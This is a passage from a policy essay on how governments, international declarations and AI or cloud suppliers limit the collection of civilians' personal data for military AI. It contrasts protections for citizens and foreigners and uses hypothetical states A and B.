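Governments more readily treat such data as sensitive when it is about their own people. A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts transfers of bulk data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, or to people and companies connected with them. Among other things, it bars brokers from selling these buyers precise location data on more than 1,000 American devices, or biometric identifiers, including facial images, of more than 1,000 Americans. The rule applies even if the data is encrypted or has had names removed. Brokers who sell such data to other foreigners must forbid them by contract to pass it on to the six countries.

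A US rule bars brokers from selling China the records of 1,000 or more Americans, but it exempts the US government's official business and does not protect foreigners' data. US Special Operations Command bought access to data from a Muslim prayer app with so many users that, even if only a small fraction of them shared their location, the data covered far more than 1,000 people.

The president warned in the 2024 order behind the rule that rivals could use Americans' data for espionage, influence operations and military action, and to develop their own AI. The United States therefore treats a rival's use of the data even for general AI training as a threat, at least when the data is sensitive. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* traces the order to an American intelligence study of commercial data and notes that Britain has begun a consultation on the same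 problem.

But the rule excludes information that is generally available to the public. It would stop A from buying Americans' location records, but not from copying their open posts. The exclusion may exist because no law could easily stop a foreign scraper. Still, the rule is strong evidence of Washington's view of purchases and much weaker evidence of its view of scraping.

Chinese law covers more. The Data Security Law of 2021 applies export controls to some data related to national security and lets the government retaliate against countries that discriminate against China over data. A company must pass a government security assessment before sending abroad the personal information of more than a million people in a year, or the sensitive information of more than 10,000. In 2023 CNKI, the country's largest academic database, cited the rules on data exports when it suspended foreign access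 to some collections of published works, including dissertations and statistical yearbooks. Chinese law also requires companies to get consent before using information that people have made public themselves if the use would significantly affect their rights.

Zhenhua claimed to hold records on more than twice as many people as would trigger an assessment if the data were Chinese and leaving the country. An official in Beijing could answer that the cases differ because Zhenhua mostly copied what foreigners had left open, while China chose to close its own data. That implies people are entitled only to the protection their own government can provide, which would leave citizens of poor states with almost none.

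A law that shields citizens' data from foreign collection does not show that the state considers such collection wrong. Nearly every state punishes foreign spies while employing its own, and few see a contradiction. When hackers stole the personnel records of about 22 million people from the US government in 2015, James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, suspected China but said that one had to admire the operation and that American agencies would not have hesitated to do the same. His remark suggests that states can defend against mass collection without thinking that the collector has wronged anyone.

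This objection defeats the charge of hypocrisy, but a government's own laws are still some of the best evidence of what its people could tolerate, which is what matters for Skerker's reciprocity test. A government that forbids the sale to a rival of location data on 1,000 of its citizens cannot tell a reviewer that such data is harmless, or that nobody could object to losing it. It can still argue that the threat from the other country is serious enough to justify the harm.

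### International declarations

States have signed several texts on closely related subjects. The OECD's 2022 declaration on government access to personal data, which all its members and the EU adopted, sets out principles that include a legal basis, legitimate aims, prior approval, oversight and redress. It mainly addresses governments that obtain data from private companies under their own laws. It would help if a state ordered a social network based there to hand over foreign users' posts, but it gives little guidance on scraping public web pages in another country.

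The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, contains little about data. Its one relevant commitment is that an armed force's own personnel should be able to understand and audit the data sources behind its systems. A state could meet that commitment by giving its officers an accurate list of every account it scraped. The declaration does not cover the privacy of the people in the data.

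The REAIM summits, a series of conferences on responsible military AI that began in The Hague in 2023, have come closest to limiting this collection. Under the first summit's call to action, data for military AI should be collected, used, shared and deleted consistently with international law and national legal frameworks, and states should set up data protection mechanisms early, including for obtaining training data. This is the only passage in these texts that plainly covers the making of Model 1, but it adds no new limit because the laws it refers to mostly allow the collection.

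Support for the summits has also weakened. China joined the call to action in The Hague but not the blueprint that 61 states endorsed in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not.

Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI in the military* (2026) sets out the organisation's requests at the UN's informal exchanges on military AI, held over three days in Geneva in June 2026. It asks states to show legality, necessity, proportionality and independent oversight for all military AI, and to treat privacy as a core obligation rather than a technical detail. It also asks companies to publish which categories of personal data they may process for armed forces, on what legal basis and with what safeguards. Companies could do this fairly easily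 without revealing operations, since a category such as "public social media posts" identifies no target. But these are a campaign group's proposals, and informal exchanges do not bind anyone.

None of the four processes has produced a rule on foreign civilians' public data. Diplomats have understandably concentrated on autonomous weapons and human control over force, because those questions concern who is killed. As a result, states have hardly discussed the data collection that a system like Model 2 starts with.

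### What suppliers refuse

Armies rent much of their AI and computing from companies, so a company's terms can restrain an army where the law does not. In the clearest case, Microsoft cut off some of Unit 8200's access to its services in September 2025 over Palestinian phone calls stored on its cloud. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and applied this principle in every country. The decision protected people who were citizens of neither Microsoft's home country nor the customer's.

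The case also shows that suppliers can see little of how customers use their technology. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that reviews had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. It changed course after journalists published details in August, and then relied on its own business records because it does not look at customers' content. The Guardian reported that the unit had quickly moved the calls elsewhere and planned to use Amazon's cloud, so Microsoft's decision made the surveillance less convenient but probably did not end it.

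Google once had a similar rule. It withdrew from Project Maven in 2018 after employees protested, and promised not to build surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms. Palantir took over the Maven work, and Google dropped the promise in 2025. PAX and Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* (2026), a study of large technology and arms companies, concludes that companies have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines. Microsoft's decision is at least a partial exception.

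The most public dispute concerned surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic, whose Claude models were the first of their kind on its classified networks, to loosen limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, arguing that powerful AI could assemble scattered, innocuous data into a full picture of anyone's life, but in the same statement it supported the use of its models for lawful foreign intelligence. The government then labelled the company a supply chain risk and excluded it from federal contracts.

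The government held that a company should not make these decisions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that one private company could not control "the rules and the policies of the United States military". This argument is serious because voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and an army that depends on a supplier's conscience may find that the supplier changes its mind during a war. Toh and Mullins, who are critical of the Pentagon, also want public control, but through stronger government expertise and oversight.

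A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026 by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

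Neither side was arguing about people in other countries. OpenAI, which kept working with the Pentagon, amended its contract to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". Privacy International objected that these companies sell their products worldwide but treat non-American users as "acceptable collateral", and that mass surveillance with AI threatens people of every nationality. It also argued that governments should regulate the accumulation and sale of bulk data by law, not leave it to secret contract negotiations.

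There are good reasons for a stricter rule on surveillance at home than abroad. Domestic surveillance can threaten the elections, courts and newspapers that keep an army under control, and a government can arrest its own citizens far more easily than foreigners. But these reasons do not justify having no rule abroad. Model 2 could lead to an attack on a wrongly identified man in B, which is worse than most of what A's citizens have to fear from their own government. Microsoft's policy shows that a company can write a limit that applies both at home and abroad.

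### Norm, habit or self-interest

A state follows a norm if it obeys a rule even when breaking the rule would benefit it, and feels obliged to explain any violation. By that standard, the rules on intercepted communications come closest to being a norm, and the rules on open data are the furthest from one.

| Restraint | Whose data it protects | Effect on open posts | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
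| Executive Order 14086 | Everyone's, in signals intelligence | Directs agencies towards public sources | In force |
| German foreign intelligence law | Everyone's, with lower protection abroad | Unrestricted reuse in the July draft | Bundestag passed a new law in November 2026 |
| British law of 2024 | Everyone's, in datasets held by three agencies | Lighter approval if people expect little privacy | Adopted partly to help train AI |
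| American framework on bought data | Mainly Americans' | Concerns bought data | A policy that a later director can change |
| US Justice Department rule | Americans' | Excludes openly available information | In effect since April 2025 |
| Chinese data export rules | People in China | Cover some published material | Security assessments eased in 2024 |
| Microsoft's policy | Civilians' everywhere | Covers mass surveillance on its services | Enforced against one unit in 2025 |
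| OpenAI's Pentagon contract | Americans' | Covers domestic surveillance only | Amended in March 2026 |

Germany has the best claim to be following a norm, because its government lost the 2020 case and parliament has had to justify every later power against the court's ruling. The American order owes more to self-interest, because Washington needed companies to be able to move data across the Atlantic. Self-interested restraint can still protect people. Armies have often treated prisoners well partly in the hope that the enemy would do the same, and a protection can outlast the bargain that produced it. But a protection that depends on trade is weakest for people whose country has nothing to offer, most clearly an enemy population in wartime.

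States show little restraint in collecting open data. Their agencies take what they can reach, mostly out of habit, and governments have written that habit into law by giving public data the lightest rules. Laws that shield a country's own data from foreign powers are motivated by self-interest. The closest governments come to a common position is that foreign powers should not buy bulk data on the locations and faces of their citizens. A norm could develop from this if two rival states promised not to buy such data about each other's people. Such a promise would be hard to verify, but a ban on buying from brokers would be easier to check than a ban on scraping, because purchases leave invoices and contracts that inspectors could examine, while a scraper can run from anywhere.

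### Country A's own rules

A's reviewers can start with what A forbids B to do. If A bars brokers from selling B its citizens' location records or facial images, A should treat buying such records about people in B as a serious intrusion, and hold Model 2 to the same standard even though its photos were copied rather than bought. With Model 1, A would be doing what most capable states allow themselves to do and few try to prevent. A could still adopt the American order's closed list of purposes and its equal retention periods for foreigners and citizens, and apply both to scraped data as well as intercepted calls. If a supplier's contract rules out mass surveillance only of A's citizens, A should ask the supplier to extend the ban to B's civilians.
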